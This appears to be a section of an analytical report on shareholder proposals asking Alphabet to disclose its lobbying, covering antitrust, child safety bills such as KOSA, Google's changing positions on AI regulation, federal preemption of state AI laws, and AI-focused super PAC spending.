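United Church Funds wrote in 2023 that Alphabet had drawn attention for funding "dark money groups" to oppose antitrust regulation, and the 2024 filers repeated the charge. ICCR (2024), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, published the 2024 text with its footnotes, which cite a June 2021 article from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, as the source for the charge.

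That month the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills, four of them aimed at technology companies. The most disputed, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, passed 21 to 20. It would have let federal regulators sue to break up companies that sell their own products on a dominant platform they own, and could have affected YouTube.

Moore (2021) reported in *Big Tech-Funded Groups Lobby Against Antitrust Bills* that more than a dozen think tanks and advocacy groups with technology funding warned against the bills. Thirteen nonprofits, led by the Chamber of Progress, signed one letter. The Chamber is a trade group founded by a former Google lobbyist and partly funded by Google, Amazon and Facebook. Gizmodo also identified Google as a backer of NetChoice and found two think tanks, TechFreedom and the R Street Institute, on Google's own list of groups it supports.

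The proponents were therefore right that Google funded opponents of the bills. But "dark money" overstates the secrecy, because Google itself named some of these groups and reporters could identify it as a backer of others. Outsiders could not see how much Google gave. The funding also does not prove that Google bought anyone's opinion, because a free-market think tank might well have opposed the bills anyway.

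On antitrust, the groups were defending Alphabet's commercial interests, and the proponents worried that Congress would mistake them for independent voices. Their concern about climate was instead that associations were working against Alphabet's stated views.

The lobbying report might have missed some of this money because it covered only organisations "of which Alphabet is a member". Alphabet could have left out R Street or TechFreedom by arguing that it was only a donor to them. The request would have been much more effective at disclosing payments to trade associations than payments to think tanks.

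Edgerton and Birnbaum (2022), in *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress’ most aggressive oversight*, reported that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021. Over that period they were fighting the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have restricted large platforms from favouring their own products. The $95 million probably covers their lobbying on every subject, so the filings can't show that all of it was spent fighting this bill, as the headline implies.

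The industry argued that the bill would weaken privacy, threaten national security and make popular products worse. Alphabet's board did not make these arguments to shareholders when it opposed the lobbying report.

### The child safety lobbying proposal

Proxy Impact, a shareholder advocacy firm, filed the 2025 proposal on behalf of Broz Family Investments (full text in Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement*, 2025). It asked the board to report on whether and how Alphabet's lobbying, including lobbying through trade associations and coalitions, was consistent with its child safety policies. It also asked the board to explain which activities it had examined, what criteria it had used and whether it had consulted anyone outside the company. The board was to consider both stated positions and what lobbyists did, such as the comments they submitted on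 bills.

This was an alignment report, so Alphabet could have met the request in full without publishing a single dollar amount.

Proxy Impact accused Alphabet of a long history of opposing child safety laws or seeking exemptions from them:

- **Congress:** Its main example was the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would give platforms a legal "duty of care" to address harms to minors such as bullying, sexual exploitation and addictive use. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that Alphabet had co-led the industry's opposition. It also listed six other bills on which Alphabet had reported lobbying, including the EARN IT Act, the REPORT Act and the STOP CSAM Act.
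- **New York:** It quoted a press report that Google and Meta were leading a push against the SAFE for Kids Act and the New York Child Data Protection Act, and put the industry's lobbying at $1 million.
- **Other states:** It said Google had opposed, or sought exemptions from, age verification laws in California, Arkansas, Louisiana and Utah.
- **Abroad:** It said Google had lobbied against child safety legislation in Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

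Proxy Impact's list of federal bills is weak evidence that Alphabet opposed child safety legislation, because a lobbying filing may not show whether a company supported or opposed a bill. The board replied that Alphabet had supported several child safety bills in 2024, including the REPORT Act and the STOP CSAM Act, which are both on the list. Alphabet may also have pressed for changes to a bill before backing it. The evidence on KOSA and the New York legislation is stronger, because reporters described Google as a leader of the opposition in both cases.

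The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but did not pass the House. Tech Policy Press blamed a campaign by Meta and other technology companies. That explanation is plausible, but the vote and the lobbying alone do not show how much the campaign mattered.

#### The board's reply

The board answered that Alphabet had already published a "Legislative Framework to Protect Children and Teens Online" in October 2023, and that the requested report would largely duplicate it. In the framework, Google supports laws that would require services to put young users' interests first in product design and would ban both personalised advertising to minors and the sale of their data. The board added that Alphabet's products already had many of the safeguards in KOSA.

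The framework describes the laws Alphabet would like. Proxy Impact wanted to know what Alphabet's lobbyists and trade associations were doing about the bills legislators had written, and the board said little about that. It named five bills Alphabet had supported, but KOSA was not among them, and the board did not say whether the company opposed it. It also did not discuss trade associations.

A company can care about child safety and still oppose a particular child safety bill. The board hinted at this when it mentioned unintended consequences and children's right to explore online. Its case would have been stronger if it had applied this argument to KOSA by name.

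#### Advice and votes

Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, sided with the board. Its *Proxy Paper* (2025) recommended voting against this proposal and a separate one on child safety metrics, but supported proposals for a report on the risks of AI data sourcing and a human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising. In discussing another proposal on the same ballot, about bias in generative AI, Glass Lewis explained that it trusts the board unless it suspects illegal or unethical conduct.

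The 2025 ballot therefore had three proposals about AI and one about lobbying, but none about lobbying on AI.

The child safety lobbying proposal won 5.25% of the vote, about a third of what the general lobbying report had won a year earlier. PRI's *Child Safety Lobbying Report at Google Inc. (Alphabet, Inc.)* includes only a few voting declarations. Kutxabank Gestion, a Spanish fund manager, opposed this narrower proposal, although it had supported the general lobbying report in 2023, according to PRI. Anima supported both. This sample is too small to explain the result.

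### Alphabet's positions on AI regulation

Google has set out its views on AI law in two long documents. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is its March 2025 submission to a public consultation on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) is a policy paper from June 2026. Both treat "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, separately from everyday applications.

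| Subject | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Federal law should override state laws that affect frontier models | The federal government should lead on national security; Google has supported some state laws |
| Checks on frontier models | Voluntary federal evaluations, which other countries would accept | A federally supervised regulator, yearly independent audits, and a statement of compliance before each major release |
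| Disclosure | No forced disclosure of trade secrets or of details that help attackers | Developers publish their safety frameworks, while audit reports stay confidential |
| Training data | Fair use should cover publicly available material | The same, with controls for website owners |
| Everyday applications | Rules for specific uses, built on existing law | The same, plus federal rules on children's use of chatbots and on watermarks |

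Google's position changed most on checks for frontier models. In 2025 it argued that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models. In 2026 it proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. It would verify developers' safety practices before they launched frontier models in the United States. The later position accepts much more regulation, though it does not strictly contradict the earlier one, which was about checks during development rather than before release.

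Google compared the proposed body with FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US stockbrokers. Its board would include industry representatives and independent directors, so companies like Google would have some say in their own supervision. Kent Walker of Google promoted the plan in a July 2026 podcast with the legal site Lawfare, *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026).

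In 2025, Google told the US government that overly broad disclosure requirements, such as those contemplated in the EU, harmed security and innovation, and urged it to deter foreign governments from restricting AI development. Lobbying in Washington can therefore concern European law. Even on a narrow reading, the shareholders' request would have covered such lobbying because it is federal.

These documents are public and detailed, which supports the board's claim that Alphabet is open about its policy views. They do not show what Google spends promoting those views.

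Eleven technology companies spent about $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), an analysis by the political reform group Issue One. Fortune (2026) listed Alphabet among the eleven and put Meta's share at $7.1 million. In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), so Alphabet spent less than that. None of these totals separates lobbying on AI from lobbying on tax, antitrust or other issues.

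### An example: federal preemption of state AI laws

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has been one of the main disputes in US AI policy since 2025. The dispute shows how much shareholders can learn about Alphabet's influence from the available records, and where those records end.

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". By June the White House was negotiating a deal that would preempt some state laws and include child safety legislation such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026).

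#### Alphabet's own lobbying

Google publicly asked for preemption of state laws affecting frontier models in March 2025, three months before the Cruz moratorium. That August, Google was among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

Google had softened its message by June 2026. It wrote that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on issues important to national security, but it did not explicitly ask for preemption. It also said it had supported state laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Google may have changed its mind, or it may still want the same result and have chosen gentler wording after the Senate vote.

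Federal lobbying reports do not show whether a company supports or opposes the bills it lists. A bill combining preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would make the reports even harder to interpret, because Google could support preemption and oppose KOSA, but its report would still list a single bill.

#### The associations

Several groups with ties to Google have also campaigned for limits on state AI regulation. The US Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium on state and local AI rules in December 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) supports temporary preemption.

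| Group | Tie to Google | Public position | Would the lobbying report have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | Member | Moratorium on state and local AI rules | Yes |
| CCIA | Member as of 2021 | Published an estimate of savings from a ten-year pause | Yes, for its lobbying |
| Chamber of Progress | Member | States should not drive AI innovation away | Yes |
| R Street Institute | Donor as of 2021 | Temporary preemption of certain state laws | Unclear |

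These are the groups' positions, not Alphabet's. The US Chamber's position looks broader than Google's, since Google in 2025 asked only for preemption of laws that affect frontier models and later endorsed some state laws on frontier models. Proponents of the lobbying report had pointed out the same kind of gap on climate.

#### What the report would have added

Shareholders would learn more about preemption from the amount paid to the Chamber of Progress, which works only on technology, than from the amount paid to the US Chamber. The US Chamber works on so many subjects that shareholders could infer almost nothing about AI from a payment to it.

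The figure would be most informative for groups that work only on AI. AI Progress (2025) is a social welfare group whose members include Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Like Google, it took part in the AI Action Plan consultation, where it stressed the value of existing copyright law, a position close to Google's. Google's membership is public, but a reader cannot tell whether the company pays the group ten thousand dollars a year or several million. If AI Progress lobbies, the requested report would have disclosed the amount, nearly all of which would concern AI.

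The report would also have collected Alphabet's payments for state lobbying in one place. That would have been useful on this issue, because companies that want Congress to override state laws also lobby the states that write them. But the proponents did not ask for Alphabet's positions, so shareholders still could not have learned which state bills Google tried to stop.

An alignment report on AI would have come closer, because it could have compared the US Chamber's position on a moratorium with Google's support for some state laws and explained what Google did about the difference. No proposal for such a report appeared on Alphabet's ballot between 2019 and 2026. Shareholders last voted on the general lobbying report in June 2024, a year before the Cruz moratorium, so its supporters could not have had this dispute in mind. But if the proposal had passed and the board had agreed to it,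 the yearly updates would have covered the whole period.

### Political money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections, which the lobbying report would not have covered. Super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June 2026, according to OpenSecrets figures in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Super PACs are political committees that may raise unlimited sums to campaign for or against candidates but may not give them money.

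That total covers the whole field and is not evidence that Alphabet contributed. Three possible sources of money also need separate treatment:

- **Alphabet:** A company gift to a super PAC would be hard to reconcile with Google's statement that it has never paid for independent campaigning, which is a super PAC's main purpose.
- **NetPAC:** Its money comes from employees, not from the company.
- **Executives:** Alphabet's executives and founders can give their own money. Such gifts may reflect their views on AI policy, but they are not corporate spending.

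NetPAC's earlier giving shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from donations. In the 2020 election cycle, it gave $4,000 to Lou Correa, a California Democrat who later voted against the Ending Platform Monopolies Act in committee, according to Moore. A gift of that size explains very little about his vote, since Correa represented a state with a large technology industry and had his own reasons to oppose the bill.
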